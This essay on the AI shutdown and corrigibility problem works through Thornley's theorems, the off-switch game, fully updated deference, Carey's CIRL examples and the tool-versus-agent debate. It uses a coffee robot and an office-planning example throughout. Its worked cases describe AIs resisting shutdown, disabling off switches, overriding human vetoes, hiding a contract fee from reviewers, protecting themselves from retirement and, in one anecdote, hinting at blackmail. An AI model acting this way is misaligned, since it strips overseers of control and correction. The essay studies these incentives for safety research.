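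*CoinRun* suggests a stronger answer to Thorstad. Learning general features is not enough if training leaves open which feature matters. A robot whose owners never interrupted it in training would have behaved the same way whether it had learned to finish the errand or to do whatever its owner currently wanted. The difference would appear only when somebody tried to stop it. Thorstad replies that such examples often involve very simple systems, and that a wider range of experience makes these errors rarer. He also agrees that training might include too few shutdown requests, but points out that this is a separate argument, which the theorem does not support. *Quantifying stability of non-power-seeking in artificial agents* (2024) takes up the related question of how fragile an agent's good behaviour is if it does not initially resist shutdown.

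The theorem's assumptions do not hold for most coffee errands. The theorem requires that the robot cannot reach any familiar state, but an office robot in its usual corridor is still in the world where it trained. A single delivery also gives the reward only once, so there is no state where the robot can keep collecting it. However, the robot's learned goal can be open-ended even when the owner's request is short. A robot that practised on thousands of single errands might have learned to value having coffee on the desk at every moment, which would give it a reason to stay switched on and guard the cup.

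### A button that the agent can protect

The theorems in *The Shutdown Problem* (Thornley 2024) start from an agent's preferences and derive what it will do about a shutdown button. They do not count how many goals lead to resisting shutdown. Here, saying that an agent prefers something means only that it acts as if it did.

In Thornley's first theorem, the agent can leave the button alone, try to prevent anyone from pressing it, or try to cause somebody to press it. These actions change only the chance that the button gets pressed. With the coffee robot's earlier figures, and no time lost by guarding, the options look like this:

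| Action | Chance of a press | Chance of coffee |
|---|---|---|
| Prevent | 0.1% | 98.9% |
| Leave | 2% | 97.0% |
| Cause | 100% | 0% |

The robot chooses to stop the button from being pressed because it prefers what happens when the button isn't pressed. If it preferred what happens when the button is pressed, it would try to get the button pressed instead.

This may seem obvious, but Thornley derives it without assuming that the agent maximises expected utility. He needs six weaker conditions:

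- The agent's preference between two options does not depend on what else is available.
- If it likes A at least as much as B, and B at least as much as C, it likes A at least as much as C.
- It thinks at least one step ahead.
- It prefers a higher chance of whatever it prefers.
- It does not mind if probability shifts between outcomes that it likes equally.
- It does not care in itself whether it tampered with the button.

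His second theorem suggests that useful agents will often prefer one state of the button to the other. He considers an agent that discovers between zero and five facts in either a short life or a long one, and that prefers more facts to fewer when the lives are equally long. There are 36 ways to pair a short life with a long one. If the agent can compare all of its options and its preferences are consistent, it can lack a preference in at most six of these pairs. In the other 30 or more, it prefers one life to the other, so it often has a reason to influence the button.

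A coffee robot has fewer outcomes to compare. A short life and a long life can each contain coffee or no coffee, which gives four pairs. If the robot cares only about coffee, it has no preference in the two pairs where both lives have the same result. It prefers to stay on only when the long life contains coffee and the short one doesn't. A robot with one small task therefore has a reason to resist shutdown in fewer situations than an agent that can always discover another fact.

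Preventing shutdown usually takes time or effort, and Thornley's third theorem covers this case. Suppose the fact-finding agent would rather discover 101 facts in the second period than 50 in the first. It is then willing to give up the 50 facts and find none in the first period if doing so delays shutdown until after it has found the 101. More patient agents will give up more to prevent an early shutdown.

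A robot on a ten-minute errand needs some patience, since it must walk for several minutes before it gets any reward. But it needs no patience beyond those ten minutes, and it will not give up more than it stands to gain. The theorem shows that a patient agent will make a sacrifice in some cases, but an ordinary errand need not be one of them. Thornley suggests training impatient agents, though he warns that every degree of impatience makes an agent either less useful or less willing to shut down.

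### The dog and the dropped find

Thorstad answers Thornley with a story about his own dog, which picks up something disgusting on a walk and drops it when he asks. The dog has an unconditional preference for eating the thing, but also a conditional preference for dropping it if its owner asks. Thorstad argues that Thornley's first theorem describes only unconditional preferences, because nobody in the theorem's setting has asked the agent to shut down.

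Thorstad thinks that adding a request changes two things. First, the agent may take the request as evidence that carrying on would lead to a bad outcome, which is also the idea behind the off-switch game. Second, an agent that cares about people's wishes will no longer be indifferent to tampering, since tampering now means disobeying someone. This removes one of the conditions of Thornley's first theorem.

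A request to shut down is the strongest evidence for doing so when it is a warning of catastrophe. An owner who stops a coffee errand has probably just changed her mind, and that gives a robot that cares only about coffee no new reason to shut down. On ordinary tasks, then, Thorstad's answer depends mostly on the agent caring about people's wishes.

Thornley gives two reasons not to rely on training agents to dislike tampering with the shutdown button. The dislike might be too weak to outweigh an unusually good opportunity, or it might be too narrow. An agent that has learned not to block a person's way to the button could still mislead her, threaten her, build a decoy button or get another machine to block her. Nobody can yet tell from the outside whether an agent has learned a general dislike of tampering or only a list of forbidden tricks. Thorstad objects that such training is needed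 only if the agent is otherwise inclined to cause catastrophes and resist requests to stop, which Thornley has not shown. He gives the example of his dog, which sometimes disobeys him but is not a danger to him.

A weak dislike of tampering may be enough for the coffee robot, because it has little to gain from disabling its switch. A narrow dislike is a greater worry, since the quiet steps a robot could take to avoid interruption on an errand hardly look like tampering. Thorstad's example also starts after the request has been made. A robot that always stops when asked could still set out while its owner is on the phone and unlikely to ask, so its conditional preference would never apply.

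## Would a planner unsure of what people want let them stop it?

The coffee robot has known its goal from the start, so an order to stop could only get in its way. A robot that aims to give its owner whatever she wants, but is unsure what that is, can learn from the order. If she reaches for the off button, she probably dislikes what the robot is about to do, so the robot has no reason to do it. Thorstad used this idea in his answer to Thornley. Hadfield-Menell, Russell and their co-authors had earlier turned it into a proof in *The Off-Switch Game*.

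### The off-switch game

In the game, a robot has one action in mind and a human can reach its off switch. The robot moves first and has three options:

- It can act at once and bypass the human, for example by disabling the switch.
- It can switch itself off, which is worth 0.
- It can wait, which means telling the human what it proposes and letting her either allow it or switch the robot off.

The action has some value U to the human, and she knows U. The robot has only a probability distribution over U, but it scores every outcome by its value to her.

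Acting at once is worth the average of U, written E[U], and switching off is worth 0. If the robot waits, a rational human allows the action when U is at least 0 and switches the robot off when U is negative, so waiting is worth E[max(U, 0)]. Because max(U, 0) is never less than U or 0, its average is never less than E[U] or 0. Waiting is therefore never worse than acting at once or switching off, and it is better than both if the robot thinks that U might be positive but might also be negative.

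This holds even for a robot that is 99.9% sure the human will like the action, although it gains very little by waiting. The proof closely resembles a theorem that the statistician I. J. Good proved in 1967. Free information cannot lower the expected result of a rational decision, because the decision-maker can always ignore it. In the game, the free information is the human's choice, which reveals whether U is positive or negative.

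The incentive to wait disappears if shutdowns are unrelated to U. Lightning, for example, is equally likely to strike the robot whether or not its owner wants the errand done, so the robot learns nothing about U from a strike. The robot in this game has no reason to get around a rational owner, but it still has a reason to get past other obstacles, such as a jammed door.

### How often can the human be wrong?

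Suppose an action is worth +10 to the owner with probability 0.6 and −10 with probability 0.4. If the planner acts at once, the expected value is 6 − 4 = 2. If it waits for the owner's decision and she never errs, she allows the action when it is good and stops it when it is bad, so the expected value is 6. Real owners make mistakes, so waiting for them is worth less than 6.

If she makes the wrong choice at a rate e, whether the action is good or bad, waiting is worth 0.6 × 10 × (1 − e) − 0.4 × 10 × e, or 6 − 10e. This is more than 2 as long as e is below 0.4. The table shows the same calculation for a robot that is 98% sure the action is good.

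| | 60% sure | 98% sure |
|---|---|---|
| Act at once | 2 | 9.6 |
| Wait for an owner who never errs | 6 | 9.8 |
| Wait for an owner who errs at rate e | 6 − 10e | 9.8 − 10e |
| Waiting beats acting if | e < 0.4 | e < 0.02 |

When the good and bad outcomes are equally large, the owner's judgement helps only if she is wrong less often than the robot's best guess. A robot that is 98% sure an action is good would be wrong 2% of the time, so it does better to act without waiting for its owner if she errs more often than that.

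Ordinary tasks mostly resemble the second column. Someone who has just asked for coffee almost certainly wants coffee, and she might easily press the wrong button or mistake this robot for another 2% of the time. Even if she never errs, waiting adds only 0.2 to the score, so a short delay or an irritated owner could outweigh the benefit. The proof assumes that asking has no such drawbacks. Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024) note in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* that Freedman and Gleave showed the original game's main results require this assumption.

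The robot can avoid the drawbacks of asking by starting the task with its off switch working. The owner can still stop it, but she may not be watching. To assess this option, we need to separate two kinds of mistake she could make, stopping a good action and failing to stop a bad one.

Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues (2017), in *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game*, make this separation. The original analysis of human error assumed that the robot's beliefs about U follow a bell curve and that people make fewer mistakes when more is at stake. Wängberg and colleagues allow any beliefs and any pattern of error, and find that the robot's best choice depends on only five numbers. These are the chance that the action is good, its average value if good, its average value if bad, and the human's chance of choosing correctly in each case. Waiting beats acting when

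(chance good) × (gain) × (rate of mistaken stops) < (chance bad) × (loss) × (rate of correct stops).

The robot has a reason to disable the switch only if the owner might mistakenly stop a good errand. If she never does, the left side is zero, and leaving the switch alone is at least as good as disabling it, however many bad errands she misses through inattention.

The smaller the possible loss from acting, the more reliable the owner must be for waiting to be the better choice. If the robot is 98% sure the coffee is welcome but unwelcome coffee would make the owner ill, at −100, waiting is better as long as she errs less than about 17% of the time. *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (Neth, 2025) describes an assistant that considers booking a hotel for its user, with a milder possible loss. The assistant believes the booking's value to her is equally likely to be anywhere between −10 and 90.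 There is a 10% chance that she dislikes the hotel, with an average loss of 5, and a 90% chance that she likes it, with an average gain of 45. Booking at once is therefore worth 40 on average, and asking first is worth 40.5 if her answer is reliable. Once the chance of a misleading answer exceeds about 1.2%, the assistant does better to book without asking.

Sometimes people would want the robot to overrule them. *The Off-Switch Game* gives the example of a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool. It would be irresponsible for the car to show the child "a big red off switch". Clark also cites a result by Milli and co-authors that a robot with a good model of an imperfect human can serve her better by acting on her preferences than by following her literal orders.

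Some apparent mistakes occur because a person has no settled preference. Suppose an owner cannot compare two cafés, one closer and one better. If the robot keeps asking her to choose, she may pick one on Monday and the other on Tuesday. Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, prove that a person forced to choose between options she cannot compare will look irrational to the robot. The robot may then give her vetoes less weight than they deserve. Benavoli et al. propose letting people answer that they cannot compare the options.

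Benavoli and his co-authors also criticise Wängberg and colleagues for modelling an irrational human as someone who seeks the worst outcome. The criticism matters little for a single veto, because a person with two options who doesn't choose the better one has chosen the worse. It matters more when the robot has to learn her tastes from many choices. In *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025), Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon use the example of a robot that learns how much butter its user likes in a risotto by watching her compare recipes. They find that if the user sometimes makes mistakes, the robot will leave its off switch enabled only if it keeps track of how unsure it is about her tastes, rather than relying on a single best guess.

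Designers could try to strengthen the robot's incentive to let people stop it by making it less sure of what they want. In simulations from *The Off-Switch Game*, this makes the robot more willing to wait, but beyond a certain point it also makes the robot less useful. The robot is most valuable when its uncertainty matches the evidence. The loss of usefulness is greater when the robot has more actions to choose from, as any robot that can walk around an office does.

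### Listening without obeying

Neth distinguishes deferring to people from learning from them. An assistant that defers must do what the user decides, while one that asks only for information can hear her answer and then decide for itself. In the hotel example with a 2% chance of a misleading answer, deferring is worth slightly less than 40, while listening first is worth exactly 40, because the assistant would book the hotel whatever she said.

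Neth accepts that the assistant is right not to defer if her answer is more likely to be a mistake than a real objection, provided the assistant's initial beliefs are reasonable. But part of the game's appeal was that designers would not have to specify human preferences correctly, because the robot would defer anyway. If people can send misleading signals, designers have to get the robot's initial beliefs right, and that may be just as hard.

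The robot might also have reasons not to listen at all. Good's theorem assumes that the robot maximises expected utility and is certain that it will revise its beliefs by the rules of probability. Neth notes that a robot designed to pay special attention to worst cases may avoid information because it could be misleading. A robot that doubts it will revise its beliefs correctly may also avoid information, and such doubts would be reasonable because the exact calculation is so demanding. These possibilities mean that deference isn't guaranteed, but they don't show that robots would often refuse to defer. Neth replies that misleading signals are common and that even one refusal could be catastrophic if the action is irreversible, though the second point has little force for a task like fetching coffee.

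A robot may also have other ways to find out what people want. *The Off-Switch Game* acknowledges that such a robot might disable the switch, investigate and then decide. In the 60% example, waiting is worth 6 − 10e. If disabling the switch and investigating don't themselves lower the payoff, a robot with an error rate of f can expect 6 − 10f from doing so. It therefore prefers to investigate if it would make fewer mistakes than its owner.

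Eliezer Yudkowsky of MIRI turned this into a general objection in *Problem of Fully Updated Deference*. A robot that is unsure of its goal defers because people know something about the goal that it doesn't. But their behaviour reveals what they know, so the robot can do better by watching them until it has learned all it can and then pursuing the goal itself. At that point it has no further reason to defer. If it foresees this, it has a reason to avoid shutdown now, so that it is still running when it finishes learning.

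Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) illustrates the objection with a machine that wants to fill the universe with paperclips in people's favourite colour. Until it knows the colour, the machine may have a reason to leave people in charge. But it could ask them, and once they answered "red" it would no longer need them.

The objection concerns a machine whose method of learning leads it to the wrong goal, since nobody would need to stop one that had correctly learned everything people want. Yudkowsky considers making the machine believe that it cannot learn any more by watching people. But a machine that believes this also has little reason to trust their decision to stop it. Designers could instead give it some uncertainty about its goal that no evidence could resolve, but it would then average over the possible goals and pursue that average like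 any fixed goal.

Russell replied that the machine would still let people switch it off, for the reasons in the original paper, and that its beliefs about what people want would start out vague and converge only gradually. He also argued that a method for learning human values is progress, just as an algorithm for computing square roots is progress over guessing their digits. Yudkowsky agreed, but answered that a method that arrives at the wrong goal wouldn't make the machine accept shutdown. The proof supports Russell only while an order to stop gives the machine information it couldn't get as well another way.

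The coffee robot reaches that limit quickly, because it can learn most of what it needs for the errand from its owner's request, without studying human values in general. She may still change her mind after it leaves, and the robot can't learn that in advance. But she could tell it by phone, so even this possibility doesn't give it a reason to protect the off switch in particular.

### When the robot is unsure about the wrong things

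The game's proof also requires the robot to treat the human's true values as possible. Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, shows what can happen when a programming error prevents this. Cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL) is the framework behind the off-switch game. In CIRL, a robot tries to maximise a human's reward without knowing at first what she values.

In one of Carey's games, a risky action is worth 2 to the human half of the time and −50 the other half, and the robot doesn't know which case it is in. A safe action is always worth 1. In 10% of games, the robot's code contains a sign error that makes it score the −50 outcome as +54. The faulty robot is still unsure whether the risky action is worth 2 or 54, but both are better than the safe action or shutting down, so nothing it could learn from an order to stop would make it obey. The −50 outcome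 therefore occurs in 5% of games and lowers the human's average result by 2.5. Since she can never gain more than 2, she loses on average whatever orders she gives.

A coffee robot could have a similar fault without a sign error. If its designer never considered that an owner might change her mind, the robot may give that possibility a probability of zero. No evidence can raise a probability from zero, so the robot would have to interpret a call cancelling the coffee as some kind of mistake.

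A trial period might not reveal the fault. Carey imagines a robot that treats a better action and a worse one as the same action. During the trial, it correctly predicts that the human will choose "the action", so its model appears perfect. After the trial, it always performs the worse one. If the better action was shutting down, the robot could ignore shutdown orders permanently.

Carey argues that people want an off switch for cases where everything else has gone wrong, so the switch should not depend on the rest of the system being right. He recommends a small shutdown module whose code people can verify separately. *Human Control* (2023) lists demanding conditions under which a CIRL system reliably shuts down when a vigilant human would want it to. For example, the human must never request an unnecessary shutdown, and the system must know everything that she observes.

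### Sure of the goal, unsure of the means

An owner who asks for coffee tells the robot what she wants but very little about how to get it. The robot may be 98% sure that she wants coffee but only 70% sure that she would approve of taking it from the machine in the director's office. If using that machine is worth +10 when she approves and −10 when she doesn't, going ahead is worth 4 and asking first is worth 7 − 10e, where e is the chance that she answers wrongly. Asking is better as long as e is below 30%. If the robot were asking whether she wants coffee, e would have to be below 2%.

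She may also know facts about the route that the robot doesn't. *The Off-Switch Game* notes that even a robot that knows exactly what a person values could choose a course of action she knows to be disastrous. Garber and colleagues study this situation with an example in which a person wants an AI assistant to delete some files. Her computer runs either version 1.0 or version 2.0 of its operating system, and the assistant has code that works on only one version. All four combinations of operating system and code are equally likely. She knows which version her computer runs, and the assistant knows which version its code works on.

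| | Old code | New code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the assistant always asks before running code, the human's best policy is to refuse on version 1.0 and agree on version 2.0, which gives an average payoff of 1. The average rises to 1.75 if the assistant runs old code without asking and asks only about new code, which could crash her computer. In this example, the assistant bypasses a perfectly rational human because she doesn't know whether the code is old or new, and because running old code on the wrong version does little harm.

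If the assistant could tell the human everything it knew, it could safely leave every decision to her. But Garber and colleagues find that an assistant that can communicate only a limited amount may defer less often than one that can't communicate at all. Giving the human more information can also make the assistant defer less often.

A machine that is highly confident about which means people will accept has no reason to ask them, just as when it is highly confident about their goal. Neth takes up Russell's example of a machine whose plan to stop climate change would permanently turn the sky orange. People want climate change stopped but may well object to an orange sky. If the machine is confident they won't mind and suspects their answer would be unreliable, it may go ahead without asking.

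The robot can also be unsure whether its owner would accept disabling the off switch as a means of getting her coffee. In the earlier example, disabling the switch raised the chance of coffee by 0.018. Suppose coffee is worth 1 to the owner, and she would lose 1 if the robot disabled the switch and she objected. The robot then does better to leave the switch alone if it thinks there is more than a 1.8% chance that she would object. This uncertainty can keep the robot from disabling the switch even when it is certain that she wants coffee.

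Uncertainty about what the owner wants offers less protection against subtler ways of avoiding interruption, such as setting out while she is on the phone, because the robot may be almost certain that she wouldn't mind. It offers no protection if the robot's scoring rule counts only coffee.

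## What changes when people carry out the plan?

When people carry out a plan, the planner doesn't need to keep running once they have it. Unlike the coffee robot, a navigation app can be switched off before the task is done, because a driver who has memorised the route can still arrive. The same is true of any plan-only planner, a system whose only output is a plan that people read and may carry out. People act on the plan after the planner has finished its work, so a step that kept the planner running would not make the plan more likely to succeed.

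Changing the planner's goal doesn't affect a plan it has already delivered either. If an engineer rewrites the scoring rule on Tuesday, Monday's plan still contains the same steps. A plan-only planner therefore has no reason to include steps to prevent its own shutdown or correction, as long as nobody needs it again to finish the task.

People can still interrupt the plan itself. Unlike the coffee robot, the people carrying it out can get bored, change their minds or find a better use for the money. Others can block it, such as a finance director who refuses to pay. These interruptions make the task less likely to get done, and the earlier inequality for guarding also applies, with p as the chance that somebody gives up on the plan or blocks it.

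When people carry out a plan, the steps that prevent interruption look different. The plan might include a non-refundable deposit, a public promise or a first step that nobody can undo, rather than tape over an off button. People often put such steps into their own plans deliberately. Someone who wants to get fit may pay for a year at the gym in January because she expects to lose motivation in February. She chooses that commitment herself, but a planner that ranks plans by the chance that she gets fit may include such a commitment without her asking for it.

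### Three scoring rules for the same task

Whether a planner favours a plan that binds people depends on what its score measures. For example, suppose an office manager asks for a plan to keep the office supplied with coffee for a year.

Plan A is to order beans month by month. If the office follows this plan to the end, it succeeds with probability 0.90, but there is a 0.10 chance that the office abandons it. Plan B adds a one-year contract with a large cancellation fee. Its chance of success if followed is lower, at 0.89, because the office can't switch to a better supplier, but the chance that the office abandons it is only 0.01. Abandoning either plan counts as failure.

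The planner could score a plan by its chance of success at any of these points:

- if people follow it to the end
- once people have accepted it, allowing for the chance that they give up
- when the planner shows it to people, allowing for the chance that they reject it as well

Suppose reviewers approve Plan A with probability 0.95. They approve Plan B with probability 0.60 if they notice the cancellation fee and 0.95 if they miss it.

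| Scoring rule | Plan A | Plan B | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success if followed | 0.90 | 0.89 | A |
| Success once accepted | 0.81 | 0.881 | B |
| Success including approval, fee noticed | 0.770 | 0.529 | A |
| Success including approval, fee missed | 0.770 | 0.837 | B |

If the score assumes that people follow the plan, Plan B gets no credit for using a contract to keep them from quitting, and the contract's small drawback puts it behind Plan A, 0.89 to 0.90. If the score includes the chance of quitting, Plan A drops to 0.90 × 0.90 = 0.81 and Plan B to 0.89 × 0.99 = 0.881, so Plan B scores higher. The ranking changes because the same forecasts are scored differently, not because the planner has become more hostile to the office manager.

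Counting approval can help or hurt Plan B. Plan B wins only if reviewers approve it more than about 87% of the time, so with these numbers it wins on average if they notice the fee less than about 22% of the time. A planner using this score also has a reason to put the fee where reviewers won't see it. A version of Plan B with the fee on the first page scores 0.529, while a version with the fee in an appendix that nobody reads scores 0.837.

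The table's scores rest on the assumption that offices are as likely to abandon a plan that is going well as one that is going badly. If people mostly quit when a plan is failing, the contract achieves much less. For example, suppose 100 offices try Plan A, ten abandon it, and eight of those ten would have run out of coffee anyway. Quitting then prevents only two successes, and Plan A's score once accepted is 0.88 instead of 0.81. If the same pattern holds for Plan B, its lead shrinks from about 0.07 to less than 0.01.

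That example also shows how a designer could get the "if followed" score wrong. Of the 90 offices that kept going, 88 succeeded, which is nearly 98%. But if all 100 had kept going, only 90 would have succeeded. A planner that learns only from completed plans will overrate any plan that people abandon as soon as problems appear. The score should estimate what would happen if people followed the plan, even in cases where they would have stopped.

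### Outsiders still count as obstacles

If a plan is scored on the assumption that people follow it, the planner has no reason to bind those people, but it still has a reason to guard against everyone else. Suppose that Plan A's 10% chance of failure includes a 3% chance that the finance director cancels the order. If the manager splits the order into amounts too small to need the director's signature, that risk falls to 1% and the plan's chance of success if followed rises from 0.90 to about 0.92, so the planner will prefer the version that avoids the director's approval.

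Much depends on who counts as following the plan. If the designer had only the office manager in mind, the director's veto is an obstacle, like a late delivery. If the designer includes everybody with authority over the coffee budget, the plan is scored as if the director agrees, so splitting the order gains nothing. Deciding who counts is easy for an office but harder for a plan that affects customers, neighbours or the public, who may have every right to object even though they aren't carrying out the plan.

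### Karnofsky's "tool AI"

A 2012 dispute was partly about which of these scores a planner would use, although nobody involved described it that way. Holden Karnofsky, then co-executive director of the charity evaluator GiveWell, criticised the Singularity Institute (now MIRI) for neglecting systems that plan without acting. *Holden Karnofsky’s Singularity Institute Objection 2*, a forum post that reprints this part of his critique, uses Google Maps as an example. The program considers several routes, scores each by factors such as distance and likely traffic, and displays the best one. A driver who doesn't like it can ask for another.

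Karnofsky called such a program a tool, as opposed to an agent. Both first calculate which action would maximise some quantity. The tool then summarises the calculation for the user, while the agent carries out the action. He accepted that a tool might misinterpret a question and rank the wrong option first. But neither of its steps is an instruction to maximise anything in the world, so he saw no reason to expect it to trick anyone. He also noted that programmers can set most software to run this way.

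His description of Google Maps matches the first of the three scores, because distance and traffic measure how good a route is if the driver takes it. A different score could change the program's suggestions without making it an agent. Suppose some drivers on long journeys give up and turn back, and the program ranks routes by the share of drivers who arrive. It could then favour roads with few exits, while still only calculating and displaying routes.

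A commenter on Karnofsky's objection found the same ambiguity in his sketch of a tool's program, which contains a function that predicts the outcome of each action. The function might predict what happens if people carry out the action, or what happens if the program outputs it. The second prediction covers everything people do after reading the output, including refusing, misunderstanding and giving up.

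In *Tools versus agents*, a reply to Karnofsky, the AI researcher Stuart Armstrong (2012) imagined a plan that kills people one at a time, starting with Abdul and Beatrice. An agent could start carrying it out at once. People following a tool's instructions would become suspicious after the first deaths and stop. Armstrong assumed that the tool would take this reaction into account, so it would not propose the plan. He concluded, however, that if plans people would stop score badly, the best plans are those that people can't stop, or won't want to stop until it is too late.

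This argument depends on how the tool scores plans. If it assumes that people follow a plan to the end, it gives the plan no extra credit for being unstoppable. It also doesn't penalize monstrous plans, so the plan that begins with Abdul could appear at the top of the list, accurately described, where everyone could reject it. A score that included people's approval would remove that plan but might replace it with one whose harm is harder to see. A commenter on Armstrong's post suggested that considering people's reactions might make the plans more deceptive but might also make them more reasonable.

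Karnofsky's tool also has to explain its plan, and Armstrong thought this might be nearly the whole problem. The most efficient plan for a large goal would probably consist of steps such as funding a laboratory, emailing a politician or typing a series of commands, and people would depend on the tool's summary to learn what the steps would achieve together. If the tool chose summaries by whether people would later agree they were good, it could score well with a plan that changed what people thought.

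Yudkowsky raised the same difficulty in his reply to Karnofsky. A chess program may recommend moving a pawn, but the full reason for the move is a search through far too many possible continuations for any person to read. He also argued that "just make suggestions" is an instruction in English, which somebody still has to turn into a program with a definite rule for choosing among suggestions.

One commenter thought Karnofsky was picturing a planner more transparent and less powerful than the one Armstrong attacked. For the office's coffee, transparency is easy because either plan fits on a page and anyone can look up the cancellation fee. Armstrong's worry about the summary becomes serious when a plan is too long or too technical for its readers to check. He concluded that even the superintelligent tool he considered seemed slightly safer than an agent.

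### Is the danger in the planner or in the plan?

In a written conversation from September 2021, Yudkowsky and the AI researcher Richard Ngo discussed the same idea for planners much more capable than people. Ngo suggested a system that makes better plans than any human but only writes them down for people to look at. Yudkowsky asked how it would select those plans. He argued that if a system designs molecular machines, it makes no obvious difference to safety whether the system sends DNA sequences straight to a laboratory or people read them and type them into an email.

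Yudkowsky replied that such a system is dangerous because its search for plans that work is strong enough, whatever form the search takes. He asked people to imagine a malfunctioning time machine that has no mind and produces whatever outputs will lead to the most paperclips. If killing the machine's builders would lead to more paperclips, its outputs may cause their deaths. In his view, the danger comes from a fact about the world, that killing the builders would lead to more paperclips.

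Likewise, a cancellation fee makes a year of coffee more likely because it makes the contract hard to leave. It has this effect whether a person, a program or a lucky guess came up with it, and even if no person or program wants the office to keep its promise. But a planner uses a fact about the world only if its search looks for that fact and its scoring rewards using it. A planner that scores plans on the assumption that people will follow them can have full information about cancellation fees and still choose Plan A.

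The brain's visual cortex recognises objects without trying to bring anything about, and Ngo asked why a system couldn't choose plans in a similar way. Yudkowsky said that a planner trained by rewarding plans that people approve would search for whatever leads people to approve. Even if the designers avoided this, he said, the system would still be looking for plans that lead to high-scoring outcomes when people follow them. He argued that a plan is a path to an outcome, so a planner has to select by outcomes.

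Ngo then proposed a planner that works on situations that aren't real. Given a description of a situation and a goal, it would write a plan for that situation, whereas an ordinary agent pursues goals in the situation it is actually in. Yudkowsky conceded that this was a coherent idea and that such a system would be "noticeably less dangerous though still dangerous". He had three reservations:

- Training might not produce a system that cares only about hypothetical situations, even if it practised on nothing else.
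- A plan that would harm its readers in the hypothetical situation might also harm the people who read it in the real one.
- Somebody could describe the real world to the planner as if it were hypothetical. The planner would then be solving real problems without any change to its insides.

In the coffee example, making the situation hypothetical removes the planner's reason to influence the plan's real readers, but the planner may still include steps that bind the people who carry it out. Suppose the planner writes a plan for an imaginary office, and its score doesn't depend on what the real manager does with the plan. It then has no reason to hide a cancellation fee from her. But if the imaginary staff are as likely to change their minds as real ones, and the planner scores success once they have accepted the plan, Plan B is still the best plan for the imaginary office. If the real manager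 copies that plan, her copy will include the fee.

Soares, who moderated the conversation, expected some readers to object that describing a plan is different from carrying it out. Yudkowsky agreed, but replied that a planner is only "one line of outer shell command away" from acting on its plans, meaning that a very short program could take each plan and execute it. He was describing how easily a plan-only planner could become an agent, which doesn't give the planner a reason to want that change. An office that never writes the extra line keeps whatever protection it gets from having people carry out the plans.

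Ngo next suggested letting through only the broad outline of a plan, hoping this would leave little room to manipulate the people who carry it out. Yudkowsky answered with a joke program that prints "Hey Richard, go save the world!" The program is safe and useless because no work went into finding the plan. He said that if a short plan could do what no human had managed to plan, the planner would have had to understand a great deal to find it, and the danger would come from that understanding.

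Ngo hoped that training could lead a planner to spend 99% of its time on the problem and 1% on manipulating the people who would carry out the plan. Yudkowsky replied that if a system designing molecular machines spent even 1% of its time on ways to kill its operators, the result would be lethal, and that the share would have to be too small for the system to complete the thought. Plan B shows why a small share can be enough, since a single clause about a fee makes the plan hard to leave, even though the rest of the year's instructions are about beans, milk and deliveries.

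Yudkowsky's replies were about plans powerful enough to change the fate of the world, and he agreed with Ngo that existing systems already beat people at many tasks without such a general search. This limit came up again that November, when Yudkowsky corrected a summary of his views by Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher. Shah had described him as accepting that a system that states plans without executing them might be a small improvement. Yudkowsky wrote that such a system is not a significant improvement if its plans are meant to be powerful enough in human hands to save the world, and that it is strategically useless if its plans are too weak to have any inhumanly big consequences.

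Shah was more hopeful. He argued that a plan carried out by people could cause extinction only if it were too complicated for them to realise where it was leading. Having a planner state plans without executing them therefore raises the level of intelligence at which it becomes that dangerous, and he thought there was a real chance that this would be enough.

A plan for a year's coffee can be useful to an office manager without having large consequences, so Yudkowsky's choice between a dangerous planner and a useless one, which concerns plans to save the world, doesn't apply. The plan's small scale limits the harm, but the plan can still contain a guarding step, such as a contract with a cancellation fee. Finding such a contract doesn't take extraordinary intelligence, so a weak planner with the wrong score could include one.

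### Plans that send people back to the planner

A plan can make the planner's survival matter again if it requires people to return to the planner for further instructions. Some tasks seem to require this. A comment under *What's Up With Confusingly Pervasive Goal Directedness?*, a forum dialogue about planning for difficult goals, gives the example of biological research. A complete plan would have to specify what to do after every possible result of each experiment, including the follow-up experiments, and would soon be too large to write down. The instruction "do the experiment, then think about the result" is far shorter, but it requires a person or a system to do the thinking.

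The same comment argues that if you ask a planner for help with a task this unpredictable, it will either find no plan, run out of time, give you a plan that involves running some other reasoning system, or give you one step at a time as you report what happens. In the last two cases, people are relying on a system that keeps making decisions during the task, even though it never touches anything itself.

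Another commenter under the dialogue applied this to a person who asks a planner how to beat a chess grandmaster. A full list of replies to every possible move would be far too long, so the person hopes for a plan like moving a pawn to d4, looking at the board and then asking for another plan. But a planner that searches for the most reliable plan must also allow for the person falling ill, becoming overconfident or otherwise spoiling things. The commenter imagined that its plan would instead be to ask the grandmaster how his trip to Madrid went, and then ask for another plan. The grandmaster realises that the planner has information about his affair and tries to lose as gracefully as he can.

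Both versions end with the person returning to the planner. If somebody switches it off after the pawn move, the person has to play a grandmaster without help. The planner's continued operation now raises the chance of winning, so any step that protects it raises the score. The remark about Madrid guards against something different, an opponent who might otherwise interfere by playing well. It also requires a planner that can suggest things other than chess moves.

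Armstrong had already made the general point in 2012 that a plan tends to work better when a highly capable planner oversees it, so the planner will score plans higher if they bring people back for more feedback. He added that even if the system had no preferences of its own, its plans would in effect have preferences about how people used it in future.

Plan C extends the coffee example by having the office manager ask the planner every month which beans to order. There is a 20% chance that the company's IT department retires the planner partway through the year. Plan C succeeds with probability 0.80 if that happens and 0.95 if it doesn't, so its overall chance of success is 0.92. This is higher than Plan A's 0.90, even when the score is calculated as if the manager follows the plan.

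Suppose the manager also moves all the company's supplier records into the planner's file format. This makes the planner harder to replace and cuts the chance of retirement to 5%. The overall chance of success rises to about 94%. The best plan now protects the planner from shutdown, even though the planner only answers questions and plans are scored only on coffee.

As with the coffee robot, there would be less reason to protect the planner if an equally good replacement were available, and none if the first answer contained everything the manager needed, as many ordinary plans do. Commenters under the dialogue disagreed about how much a fixed set of instructions could achieve even in chess. One thought a good coach could write a page of instructions that would beat a weak player at least once. Another doubted that any such instructions would let a beginner beat a halfway decent opponent.

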